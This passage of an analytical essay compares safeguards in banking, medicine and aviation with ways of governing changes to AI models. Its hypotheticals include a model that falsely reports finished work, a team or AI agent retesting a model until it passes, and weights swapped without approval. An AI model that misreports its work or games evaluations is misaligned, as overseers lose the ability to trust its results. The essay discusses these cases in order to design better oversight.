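They nevertheless approved a formula with an arithmetic error, which the bank's task force on the losses later described. The modeller meant to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but a spreadsheet divided it by their sum, which is twice as large. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, dividing the change of 10 by the average, 105, gives 9.5%, while dividing by the sum, 210, gives 4.8%. The error made markets look about half as volatile as they were, and Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reports that it lowered the value at risk. It may not explain the whole drop, because the new formula also differed from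 the old one in design.

### Why the reviewers gave way

The investment office pressured the bank's model reviewers. One January email in the Senate record contains the instruction to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation and QR" (the bank's Quantitative Research team). The email proves only that somebody meant to apply pressure, but the task force found some evidence that the Model Review Group had hurried because of it, and may have been more willing to overlook operational flaws.

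According to the magazine CFO, the group's reviewers had found that staff calculated the figure on spreadsheets and that the process was "error prone". They approved the formula with a plan for the office to automate the calculation, but the office never did. Objections also led to nothing in the extra inspections in Gujarat. If the reviewers had withheld approval until the automation was finished, the office would have had to reduce its positions or ask openly for an exception. Whoever rebuilt the calculation might also have noticed the wrong divisor.

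The office's risk managers were a poor second line of defence. CFO reports that the task force found some of them didn't consider themselves independent enough to challenge the office's practices. The office's risk committee met infrequently, and its new chief risk officer was learning the job while the traders built up their positions.

The Quantitative Research team gave a better-founded warning. It calculated a second measure of how much a portfolio could lose in a very bad year. At the end of February the figure for the investment office reached $6.3 billion, up more than 300% in under seven weeks. A senior risk manager in the office called it "garbage". The team's head defended it, pointing to $33 billion of new derivatives. But the bank used this measure to calculate its capital requirement, not to manage daily risk, and trading continued until 23 March. The team had the competence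 and the distance from the traders that effective challenge requires, but it lacked the necessary influence.

Levin is too generous in calling the measure accurate because the final loss came so close to it. The $6.3 billion was a worst case for markets under severe stress, with 99% confidence that losses would not exceed it, and the actual loss happened in fairly calm markets. The match may have been a coincidence, or the measure may have been too low. Still, a jump of that size deserved an investigation, and Levin is probably right that acting on it in early March would have prevented some of the most damaging trades.

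The investment office may have acted in good faith. A formula can overstate risk, and one employee thought the new version explained recent movements much better than the old one. A ban on any change that lowers reported risk would keep formulas that overstate it. But people who want a lower figure search hard for reasons the current one is too high and have little cause to check whether it is too low. In March, someone in the office who wanted to avoid shrinking the portfolio wrote, "We need to win on the methodology". A reviewer can compensate by focusing on errors that would favour the proposer, such as one that halves a volatility.

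The bank's investigation also had a problem with independence, because Michael Cavanagh, who led the task force, was co-chief executive of JPMorgan's corporate and investment bank. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan’s London Whale review*, pointed out that the task force's views on the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, agreed with the conclusions Dimon had already reached about himself. The task force's findings on Dimon therefore deserve the most suspicion, while its findings on the formula are easier to believe because they embarrassed the bank and fit the emails that Senate investigators obtained.

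JPMorgan Chase tried to give its risk staff more standing. The bank reported in its *Form 8-K* (2013), a filing with the US securities regulator, that its board had accepted several recommendations. A board committee would have to agree before anyone hired or fired the chief risk officer, and the bank would consult it on that officer's pay. The committee would also receive more systematic reports on the approval of models. These measures protect the chief risk officer, but a reviewer several levels down still needs her managers to back her when a profitable trading desk complains.

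Levin wanted regulators to give banks less discretion and promote standardised models. That would reduce conflicts of interest by making it harder for a trading desk to design its own risk measure, but if the standard model were wrong, many banks would make the same mistake.

### The 2026 revision

On 17 April 2026 the two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) retains effective challenge, which still requires expertise and the standing to bring about changes. The regulators ask for "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity", but have dropped the general expectation that validators neither developed nor use the model. They now hold that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is "rather than on organizational structure", but they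 tell banks to deal with potential conflicts of interest, such as clashing incentives between developers and validators.

The JPMorgan case partly supports them, because a separate group did a poor review. But reviewers inside the investment office would have faced even more pressure, so the separation may have been too weak rather than useless. Structure is also easier to check than rigour. A bank examiner can see from a staff list whom a validator reports to, but has to repeat some of the validator's work to judge its quality.

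The regulators also accept that an urgent business need may justify using a model before validation is complete. They suggest controls for that period, such as limits on the model's use or closer monitoring. A desk over its risk limit could easily call its need for a new formula urgent. A sensible control would be to keep enforcing the limit with the old formula.

The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, whereas the previous version applied to all banking organisations, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance also doesn't count simple spreadsheet arithmetic as a model. JPMorgan's formula would still count as a model because it applied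 statistical theory to estimate losses, but a reviewer might now be tempted to assume that checking the spreadsheet's arithmetic is someone else's job.

The guidance does not cover agentic AI or generative AI, which produces text, code or images. The regulators describe both as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave banks to choose suitable controls. If a bank lets an AI agent rewrite its credit-scoring formula, the guidance covers the formula but not the agent. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* reports that the regulators expect to issue a request for information about such systems. The request was still being planned in July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

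### Could an AI company copy the arrangement?

An AI company could hire validators who build no models, pay them from a separate budget and require their consent to important changes. It could also rank changes by materiality, which bank regulators judge by a model's purpose and how much depends on its output. A new threshold for releasing a model would rank high.

The evidence available to bank validators is harder to copy. They can compare a value-at-risk estimate with actual gains and losses every trading day. At 95% confidence, losses should exceed the estimate on about 12 or 13 of 250 trading days. If daily gains and losses follow a bell curve and the estimate is half as large as it should be, losses would exceed it on about 51. A validator can show that record to a reluctant executive. A company that changes its test for deception in an AI model has no comparable daily count of the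 test's errors.

Even the banks' evidence depends on honest records. JPMorgan found that the London traders had understated their losses by overvaluing their positions, and it added $660 million to their reported first-quarter losses. Anyone who checked the formula against the reported losses would have relied on figures from the same traders whose risk it measured. An AI company's validators would likewise need their own access to raw test results.

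The company could also adopt a rule that would have made JPMorgan's shortcut much harder. A team over a limit would stay bound by the old measure until validators had run both measures side by side and explained the difference. Suppose the company won't release a model that falsely reports finished work more than 2% of the time. Ana's model scores 3%, and her team proposes a better grader that puts it at 1.5%. Under this rule, the model still fails until the validators have read the cases on which the graders disagree. The rule would sometimes delay a real improvement. Managers could grant an exception, but they could not call it a technical correction.

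Competence may be scarcer in AI research than at a bank. JPMorgan's modeller knew what his formula was supposed to do, while AI researchers increasingly approve work they haven't read. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They propose that independent auditors pick pieces of research and question the people responsible, who must answer without help from AI. If nobody on the team could explain a key part, work on that part and any release that depends on it would stop until somebody could. Repeated failures would suspend the unit's authority to release anything.

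This would give auditors the influence that JPMorgan's reviewers lacked. Asking the modeller to explain his spreadsheet line by line might well have exposed the error. Bodkin and colleagues also expect the prospect of an audit to make researchers more careful, but Mosier and colleagues held airline pilots accountable and found no significant difference. The power to stop work is a stronger argument for the proposal, which nobody has yet tested.

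In the audits, researchers would have to explain their design and code, but not why a model behaves as it does, since nobody in the field can fully explain that. This limit matters for self-modification because Ana could pass by describing exactly how the agent produced its training examples, even if nobody knew what they teach the model.

JPMorgan and its shareholders bore most of the $6.2 billion loss, so once senior managers understood what had happened, they had a strong reason to want tougher validators. If an AI company releases a model that deceives its users or damages other people's systems, much of the harm may fall on outsiders, which would give the company's managers less reason to want validators who are willing to reject changes.

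## Rules that require two people to agree

One safeguard against a biased or inattentive approver is to require a second. The European Union's AI Act requires this for one use of AI, remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people by comparing their faces or other physical traits with a database. Under the fifth paragraph of *Article 14*, which covers human oversight of high-risk systems, an organisation that uses such software may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The lawmakers explain in a recital, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, that an incorrect match can have significant consequences for the person concerned.

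The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police and border agencies are among the most likely users of this software, so the exception could exclude many of the cases the rule would otherwise cover. The rule is also not yet in force. According to National Law Review, an amendment in July postponed its start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

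Under this rule, the software proposes a match and two people approve it. The organisation using the software can choose and pay both of them, and one may be the system's operator. Either can prevent action by declining to confirm. The word "separately" suggests that both must look at the evidence, but the article does not prohibit one from hearing the other's verdict first. The European Commission's *Article 14* page mentions the danger of relying too much on an AI system's output. There is also a risk that the two people rely too much on each other.

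The best-known precedent is the American two-person rule for nuclear weapons. Nobody may be alone with a weapon or its critical components, and each of the two people present must know enough to recognise a wrong or unauthorised step by the other. The rule mainly protects against a rogue individual, whereas an approver of AI changes more often must find unintended faults.

### The arithmetic of added approvers

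Suppose two approvers each miss 20% of bad changes, and every change needs the consent of both. If their misses are independent, both will miss 20% of 20%, or 4%, of bad changes.

In practice, approvers' errors are often correlated. The correlation, r, is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both people always miss the same changes. If each person misses a share m, the share that both miss is:

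m² + r·m(1 − m)

Here m² is the overlap expected by chance, and r·m(1 − m) is the extra overlap due to correlation. With m = 0.2 and r = 0.5, the total is 0.04 + 0.08, or 12%. The second approver therefore catches only two-fifths of the first approver's misses, instead of the four-fifths expected if their errors were independent.

A blind spot that all approvers share limits how much adding more of them can help. Suppose each person misses 20% of bad changes, and half of those misses come from faults that nobody on the panel can recognise, such as harmless-looking data that trains a model to report unfinished work as complete. These faults, 10% of all bad changes, get through however many people review them. Each person also misses one in nine of the other bad changes, but extra approvers soon catch nearly all of what one person misses there.

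| Approvers who must all agree | Bad changes approved if misses are independent | Bad changes approved if half of each person's misses come from a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

A company may therefore do better with a weaker second approver who makes different mistakes. If one person misses 20% of bad changes and another independently misses 40%, only 8% get past both. If both approvers miss 20% but their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 12% get past both. The weaker approver is the better choice as long as she misses less than 60%. But an approver who catches very few bad changes adds little protection, like the testers whose refusals barely improved on Anthropic's classifier.

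### Pairs in the cockpit and on the ward

*Automation bias and errors* (2000), by Skitka and colleagues, describes a second experiment from Skitka's NASA report. The experiment again used the simulated flights and the fallible computer aid, and compared 48 students flying alone with 48 pairs. One member of each pair flew and pressed all the buttons. The other helped watch the instruments while solving multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

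On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events (about 31%) and followed 3.25 of the wrong instructions. Having a partner made no significant difference to either number. If two partners had each missed events independently at that rate, a pair would have missed only 0.6 events on average. The experiment was probably large enough to detect a benefit of that size.

Skitka's team also tried telling students to verify all of the aid's output, and displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Neither helped significantly. Teaching students about the two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 with ordinary training to 2.59, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

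The multiplication problems may have distracted the co-pilots, and the participants were students rather than pilots. In a parallel study published in 2001, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that professional crews made the same kinds of error. That study had no matching group of pilots flying alone, so it is weaker evidence about what a second person adds.

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a drug before a patient receives it. In an independent double-check, each nurse works out the correct drug and dose separately. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by reading out the dose she has calculated. In the study *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. A reviewer who did not know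 how the nurses had checked each dose then looked for errors.

Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses completed one for 94% of these, but only 36 of the checks, about 1%, were independent. Almost all the others were primed. Doses with a completed double-check had 11% lower odds of an error than the rest, a difference that chance could easily explain. This is a reason to doubt primed checks, but 36 independent checks are far too few to show whether that kind works better. An earlier review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, had the same problem, because only three of the studies it covered reported whether and how they distinguished the two kinds of check.

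Double-checking was optional for the other 1,577 doses, and nurses chose to do it for 416 of them. The odds of an error were 29% lower for the doses they double-checked. Nurses who ask for a check when they feel unsure may take it more seriously than nurses who are following a rule. But these checks were not assigned at random, so the nurses who asked for them may simply have been more careful.

*Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a randomised trial published in March 2026, tested independent checks by planting errors in simulated drug rounds. In the trial, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals checked the rounds, sometimes alone and sometimes in pairs. Nurses working alone caught 66.3% of the errors, while pairs caught 77.7%. If the two nurses' misses had been independent, pairs would have caught about 89%. By the formula above, the result implies a correlation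 of about 0.49 between their misses, although part of the shortfall may come from nurses making less effort in pairs.

Working in pairs helped only the experienced nurses. Those with at least five years in the job caught 82.5% of errors in pairs and 63.2% alone. Less experienced nurses caught 67.0% in pairs and 73.0% alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Pairs also took about five minutes longer over each set of drugs.

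### Why two people may check less than one

The less experienced nurses caught 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers. This fits diffusion of responsibility, in which people who share a duty each feel less need to carry it out fully. Two approvers may each skim a change because each expects the other to read it closely.

Sharing the job can make each approver miss more problems, which can cancel the benefit of having a second approver even if their errors are unrelated. If each person's miss rate rises from 20% alone to 45% when sharing, the two together miss about 20% of problems, the same as one person working alone.

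In an experiment in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants had to check an automated system while doing other tasks. People who worked with a partner and expected the researchers to judge only the team's result found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the partners' combined results were no better than one person's. When partners instead expected feedback on their individual performance, each checked about as well as a person working alone, so the pairs found more failures.

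People do not always make less effort when they work in pairs. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) asked people to search blurred images for the letter E, a task that imitated reading mammograms. People working alone found 40% of the targets. The combined results of two people who could not see each other's marks included 71% of the targets, slightly more than the 65% expected from independent searchers.

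In Cymek's other experiment, the second inspectors saw marks they believed came from a colleague, and spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors. But when the supposed colleague stopped marking targets, the second inspectors found nearly as many targets as people working alone. Each group had only about 20 people, and the partners were strangers who never spoke, unlike colleagues in an AI company, who know who is senior and whose project is late.

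*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review of 14 studies, includes one in which junior nurses were reluctant to challenge senior ones. In another, nurses were less likely to double-check when they had confidence in their colleagues. At one British children's hospital, nurses completed most steps of the double-check more than 90% of the time, but independently checked dose calculations, a step that required the second nurse to think for herself, less than a third of the time.

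### Keeping the verdicts separate

A company can reduce deference by having each approver record a verdict and reasons before seeing the other's or discussing the change. Discussion is still useful afterwards because one approver may know something the other doesn't, as happened at Boeing with the single sensor. The company could keep the original verdicts and require a written reason from anyone who changes a refusal to an approval. It could also use those records to identify approvers who never disagree with their colleagues.

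Approvers from different organisations are less likely to share the same training, tools and hopes for a project. They may still depend on the same source of information, as the FAA and Boeing did when the FAA relied on Boeing's descriptions of MCAS. If Ana and Ben both have to approve the cheaper training run, at least one of them needs to review it without the AI agent's summary.

A named person should also be accountable for each verdict. Individual feedback helped in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, while imposing accountability on airline pilots made no significant difference in the experiment by Mosier and colleagues. But those pilots flew alone, so they had nobody to leave the checking to. Individual accountability may restore the effort that people lose when they share a task, but not make them more careful than they would be alone. Dividing the work, so that Ana answers for the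 data and Ben for the tests, would make responsibility even clearer, but each part would then have only one checker.

### The price of a veto

The arithmetic so far assumes that any one approver can refuse a change. The usual objection to this rule is that it also blocks good changes. Suppose each approver misses 20% of bad changes and wrongly refuses 10% of good ones, and that all these errors are independent.

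| Approval rule | Bad changes approved | Good changes refused |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 20% | 10% |
| Two, who must both agree | 4% | 19% |
| Three, who must all agree | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| Three, by majority vote | 10.4% | 2.8% |

A majority vote of three does better than a single approver on both counts, which makes it attractive for routine work. But it lets two people outvote the only one who has noticed a fault. At Boeing and JPMorgan, warnings came from a few people with particular knowledge, and their colleagues might well have outvoted them.

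Whether a veto is worthwhile depends on how common bad changes are and how much harm they do. Suppose a company considers 1,000 changes, of which 20 are bad. A single approver lets four bad changes through and refuses 98 good ones. Two approvers who must agree let through fewer than one bad change on average but refuse 186 good ones. Adding the second approver stops about three more bad changes but blocks 88 more good ones, or roughly 28 good changes for each bad one. The second approver is therefore worthwhile only if approving a bad change does more than about 28 times as much damage as refusing a good one.

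This ratio stays the same if the approvers' misses and false alarms are equally correlated, because the second approver then stops fewer bad changes but also blocks proportionally fewer good ones. The ratio gets worse when the approvers share blind spots but raise false alarms independently. With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses and none between their false alarms, the second approver blocks about 55 extra good changes for each extra bad one stopped. In Cymek's experiment with hidden marks, pairs raised 3.0 false alarms per 320 images, compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

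The objection is therefore strong for routine changes that are easy to undo, such as an edit to an agent's notes. A veto is easier to justify for a decision to train a successor or replace a safety test, because a false refusal may delay the work by a few weeks, while a false approval could pass a fault into every later model. The proposer can also improve a refused change and submit it again.

The rules should also limit resubmission. If a team can take the same bad change to a new pair of approvers each time, and each pair has a 4% chance of passing it, the change has about an 18% chance of being approved within five attempts. The original approvers should review the new submission, or their objections should go with it to the next reviewers.

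### Shared control over AI training

Two designs from 2026 apply approval rules to what AI systems read and learn, but neither requires two independent approvers. *ContextNest* (2026) manages documents that AI agents use as sources of information. Its governed mode applies ordinary separation of duties, so nobody can publish a version they wrote, even if they are a reviewer. The software enforces this rule when a document's status changes, so users cannot get around it by altering the app on their own computers.

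*Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* (2026) describes a six-stage loop for improving a model that gives security advice. Each stage has an owner, an automated check and an audit record. The loop starts with the simplest and most reversible change, and it alters the model's weights (its learned parameters) only after simpler changes prove insufficient. The early stages run automatically, but a person must approve each new model before it reaches users.

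The project also had a change that no approver saw, when an automatic file migration replaced the weights behind two of the test conditions during an evaluation without any operator action. Requiring more approvers does not prevent changes that bypass approval. The paper recommends recording which model produced each response and discarding any run in which the model changed or the record is missing.

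A more ambitious proposal would give several parties control over the hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests modifying AI chips so that they process a job only if every required party has signed it cryptographically, using a secret digital key to authorise that exact job. The parties could include government regulators, independent auditors or an international body. Another version would use digital votes and vetoes to allocate large amounts of computing power. The paper calls the idea speculative and says it may be justified only in extreme scenarios.

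Such a lock would make a refusal hard to ignore, a protection that neither the auditors in Gujarat nor JPMorgan's reviewers had. It would work best for large training runs. A short edit to a safety test needs hardly any computing power, so it would need a different safeguard.

The people holding the keys would also need to know what they were authorising, and a company may not want to show outsiders its data or methods. The paper suggests zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical way to prove a statement is true without revealing anything else. A company might use one to prove how much computing power a run would need. But a proof covers only a precisely stated claim, and nobody can yet specify in advance everything that would make a trained model safe. An outside approver would need access to the evidence itself to judge whatever the proofs can't cover.

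The paper also warns that a veto could give each party that holds one enormous power. A regulator might delay a run for political reasons, and an auditor with ties to a competitor might do so for commercial ones. A deadline would limit such delays, but the company would have to decide what happens when an approver does not answer in time. Counting silence as refusal would let one party block a run by doing nothing, while counting it as consent would let changes through unread when an approver is overworked.

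## Blinded judges and rules fixed in advance in medicine

A company that tests a new drug wants the drug to work, and so do many of the doctors who run the trial. One safeguard is to limit what these people know while they can still affect the result. Researchers often use blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who is receiving the drug. They also decide before the trial starts what would count as success.

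### A committee that sees what the company can't

A large trial can last for years, and somebody needs to check before it ends whether the drug is killing patients or clearly saving them. The drug's maker is a poor choice for this job, because early results could tempt it to change the trial in the drug's favour. The usual solution is a data monitoring committee, a group of outside experts who study the results as they accumulate and advise whether to continue, change or stop the trial. Advisers to the US National Heart Institute proposed such committees in 1967, because they didn't expect people who had designed or were running a trial to be fully objective about its early results.

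The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs and medical devices in the United States. Its current thinking on these committees is in the FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft that would replace guidance from 2006. The trial's sponsor, usually the drug company, normally appoints the members and pays them. The FDA recommends that members:

- have no part in designing or running the trial
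- have no continuing financial ties to the sponsor or its direct competitors, apart from their fee for serving
- have no financial interest that the result could substantially affect
- are not known for strong views on the treatment.

The last condition covers a non-financial conflict of interest. A professor who has spent ten years arguing for a treatment may be unable to judge it fairly even if she owns no shares in its maker.

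These are recommendations. US rules require a committee only for certain emergency trials that enrol patients without their consent, although the FDA strongly recommends one whenever patients risk death or serious illness. According to *Interim Monitoring* (2023), a set of University of Washington lecture slides, a committee usually has three to nine members and meets once or twice a year.

The committee is often the only group that sees how patients on the drug are doing compared with the other patients. The sponsor's staff can join the open part of its meetings to discuss matters such as recruitment and missing data. Only the committee and the statistician who prepared the figures attend the closed part, where they compare the treatments. The FDA treats results as unblinded even when the groups are labeled only A and B, since a reader could guess which is which.

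The committee can recommend stopping a trial, but the sponsor decides. The lecturers at the University of Washington report that sponsors almost always agree. One likely reason is that a sponsor who hasn't seen the results has little basis for disputing them. The FDA can ask for the committee's records after the trial ends.

Drug companies therefore choose and pay the committee, much as factories in Gujarat once chose and paid their auditors. A member who wants to serve on more committees has a reason to please the sponsor. The FDA addresses a related problem by recommending that each committee's written rules include a check on whether members also serve on committees for related or competing products. But it doesn't ask for members to be assigned at random or paid from a shared pool. The arrangement relies much more on controlling information and on rules the committee agreed to before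 it saw any results.

The FDA also warns against defining independence so strictly that it excludes the most knowledgeable researchers, who have usually worked with others in their field. Its solution is to let the sponsor's experts explain the trial in the open session and keep them out of the closed one. An AI company could divide a review of a long training run in the same way. Engineers would explain crashes and costs, but only the reviewers would see how the new model's safety scores compared with the old model's. This would be practical only if the engineers didn't need those scores to repair the run.

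### Why the rules come first

A trial in France and the United States tested whether the drug AZT could stop mothers from passing HIV to their babies. The researchers planned to enrol 636 pairs of mothers and infants. When they knew the HIV status of 363 babies, 13 in the AZT group had the virus, compared with 40 in the group given a placebo (a dummy treatment). The monitoring board had to judge whether this was enough evidence.

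Statisticians express such a difference as a z-score, which is the difference divided by the variation that chance would typically produce. In a single test at the usual 5% level, a difference counts as significant if its z-score is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens 5% of the time if the drug does nothing. The AZT result had a z-score of 4.03.

The 5% figure assumes that researchers look once. If they look several times and stop at the first significant result, chance has several opportunities to mislead them. The University of Washington slides give the risk of at least one false positive when a treatment has no effect:

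| Number of tests | Repeated looks at the same growing data | Separate tests on fresh data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 19.3% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 64.2% |

The risk is lower in the middle column because each look includes the patients from the previous one, so the results tend to agree. With fresh data, each test has an independent 95% chance of avoiding a false positive, so the chance that all five avoid one is 0.95⁵, or 77.4%. The 1978 paper *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* extends the calculation for growing data to 1,000 looks, which give a false positive 53% of the time, and the chance approaches 100% as the number of looks increases.

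Committees can look several times safely if they demand stronger evidence at each look. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published the best-known set of thresholds in 1979. For five equally spaced looks and a total false-positive risk of 5%, they are:

| Look | Share of the data collected | z-score needed to stop | Chance of a z-score this extreme at that look if the drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
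| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.84% |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 4.1% |

Each threshold is 4.56 divided by the square root of the look's number, so the fourth is 4.56 divided by 2. This requires the same total lead for the drug at every look. Chance variation in the total grows with the square root of the number of patients, so a fixed lead produces a smaller z-score as the trial gets bigger. At the first look, the lead has to come from a fifth of the patients, so the average benefit per patient must be five times as large as at the end.

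Being strict early makes sense because the first results are unstable and staff may still be learning the procedures. At the last look, the threshold is only slightly above 1.96, so the trial is almost as likely to detect a real benefit as one with no early looks. Stuart Pocock's alternative uses 2.41 at all five looks, which makes success too hard at the end, and he later advised against it.

An older method, which requires a z-score of 3 at every early look but only 1.96 at the last, can count a trial as a success even though its evidence has weakened. A drug might miss the threshold with 2.9 at the fourth look, do badly among the remaining patients, and still pass with 2.1 at the end. O'Brien and Fleming's thresholds fall as steeply as possible without allowing this.

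The AZT result, based on 57% of the planned data, was well above 3.23, the threshold that applies at 40% of the data. It would not have met the threshold at the first of five looks.

Looking at results early requires few extra participants if researchers plan for it. In *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, a paper on experiments that companies run on their websites, adding one early look with these thresholds raised the maximum sample from 500 people per group to at most 519.

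Committees don't apply the thresholds mechanically. A drug may clearly work and still need more testing for side effects. The FDA also expects a committee to stop a trial for harm on weaker evidence than it would need to stop one for benefit. That makes false alarms about harm more likely, but a false alarm causes a delay, while a false finding of benefit could put a useless drug on the market.

### Retesting an AI change until it passes

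An AI team can make the same mistake as a researcher who keeps looking. Suppose, as before, that a company won't release a model that falsely reports that it finished a task more than 2% of the time. Ana's model has a true rate of 3%. The test uses 500 tasks, so a model passes if it makes at most ten false reports. Ana's model would make 15 on average, but it would pass by luck about 11% of the time.

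If Ana's team fails and tries again with 500 new tasks, the model gets another 11% chance of passing. With five attempts, it has a 46% chance of passing at least once. If it passes, the approver sees a genuine test report, and nobody has cheated or altered a result. An AI agent could run the test dozens of times overnight without anyone deciding to keep trying until it passed.

The simplest remedy is to count every attempt. Over 2,500 tasks, the model would make about 75 false reports against a limit of 50, and its chance of passing would be well below 1%. This works only if the system that runs the tests keeps a record the team can't edit, and the approver sees the failures as well as the pass.

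Combining results from several attempts doesn't work if the team changes the model between them, because the totals then describe several models. The company can instead limit the number of attempts in advance and make each one harder to pass by luck. If a worthless change has a 1% chance of passing each test instead of 5%, its chance of passing at least one of five attempts on fresh data is 4.9%. The team also shouldn't practise on the tasks that decide the outcome. It could use one set of tasks while making repairs and test the finished model once on another.

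### What happens when assessors know

A stopping rule can't help if the people recording the results let their hopes influence what they record. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, looked for trials in which some assessors knew which treatment each patient had received and others didn't. They found 21 with usable data, covering 4,391 patients. Most of the assessments needed some judgement, for example about whether a wound had healed or how severe a patient's chest pain was.

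On average, assessors who knew which patients had received the treatment made it look better. The researchers compared odds ratios, which divide the odds of failure in the treated group by the odds in the comparison group, so a lower figure favours the treatment. The odds ratio from unblinded assessors was 0.64 times the one from blinded assessors, an exaggeration of 36%. Suppose blinded assessors find 50 failures among 100 treated patients and 60 among 100 others, an odds ratio of 0.67. This bias would lower the ratio to about 0.43, as if there had been only 39 failures among the treated patients.

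The bias came from a small number of patients. In the 12 trials that reported agreement, blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on about 78% of patients in the typical trial, and reclassifying about 3% of patients would have removed the bias. In one trial of a treatment for multiple sclerosis, reclassifying two of the 140 patients would have been enough. An approver can therefore judge nearly every case fairly and still reach the wrong conclusion if her few errors all favour the same side.

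Unblinded assessors recorded fewer failures than blinded assessors in both groups, 18% fewer among comparison patients and 35% fewer among treated ones. Because they didn't rate the comparison group more harshly, their bias looks more like hope than an attempt to rig the result.

The exaggeration also varied a lot between trials. In six of the 21, the unblinded assessors were no more optimistic than the blinded ones. The true average could plausibly be as small as 4% or as large as 57%. The trials were also unusual in having both kinds of assessors, and none measured an outcome as clear as death.

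Later research is more mixed. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, combined three studies, covering 83 trials, that compared blinded and unblinded assessors within the same trials. Unblinded assessors exaggerated treatment effects by 14% on average. But *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects* (2020) compared blinded trials with different, unblinded trials and found no average difference. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* covered 858 trials and likewise reports no difference in side effects between trials with blinded assessors and those without.

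These results conflict less than they seem to. Trials that blind their assessors may differ from other trials in many ways, and those differences can hide a bias or make one appear where there is none. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* gives this as a weakness of the 2020 comparison. Most of those differences disappear when a blinded and an unblinded assessor judge the same patients in the same trial, so studies of this kind are better evidence that knowing the treatment can bias an assessor. The comparisons between trials are still a reason to doubt that the average effect in medicine is as large as 36%. The researchers behind the 2020 study accept that blinding may matter less than people believe, but still recommend it as a safeguard.

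Much of the evidence about AI models also depends on judgement. Somebody may have to read a conversation and decide whether the model misled the user or made a mistake. If 3% of such decisions are biased in favour of the new model, a company could approve a change that made the model less honest.

### Naming the test before the result

Researchers can also mislead themselves by choosing what to emphasise after seeing the results. A heart trial might measure deaths, heart attacks, strokes, blood pressure and time in hospital. If a treatment does nothing and a trial has ten independent measures, there is a 40% chance that at least one will show a significant difference. Registration guards against this by making researchers state their main measure on a public website before they have results.

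Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main measure, compared with two (8%) of the 25 published from 2000 onwards.

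All of the later trials had registered before publication, unlike any of the earlier ones. Seven of the 30 earlier papers didn't specify a main measure. Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the later trials reported a significant benefit on another measure related to heart disease. Without registration, researchers might have presented some of those benefits as their main results, and the success rate might have fallen much less.

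Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations for the drop in positive results. About 60% of trials used placebos in both periods, so the drop probably didn't come from comparing new drugs with effective treatments more often, which would have made a benefit harder to show. Better methods should have made real benefits easier to detect. Drug companies had contributed money or medicines to nearly all the later trials, and their influence would be expected to produce more positive results.

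Two explanations are harder to dismiss. Ordinary care for heart patients kept improving, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute became more involved in designing and running its trials. All the later trials in the sample were registered, so the study can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show that registration caused the fall.

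The later rate of 8% also seems unusually low. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, 33 of 120 very large trials (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on their main measure. The study of heart trials is good evidence that results looked very different once researchers had to commit themselves in advance, but weak evidence of how much of the difference the commitment caused.

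An AI company can do the equivalent by naming the deciding test before anyone runs it. If a team measures a change on forty tests and chooses three for its summary, the approver can't tell whether the change is good or the team picked lucky results. The team can still report a surprising gain on another test, but should treat it as a reason to run a new experiment rather than as grounds for approval.

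### Approving future changes to medical software

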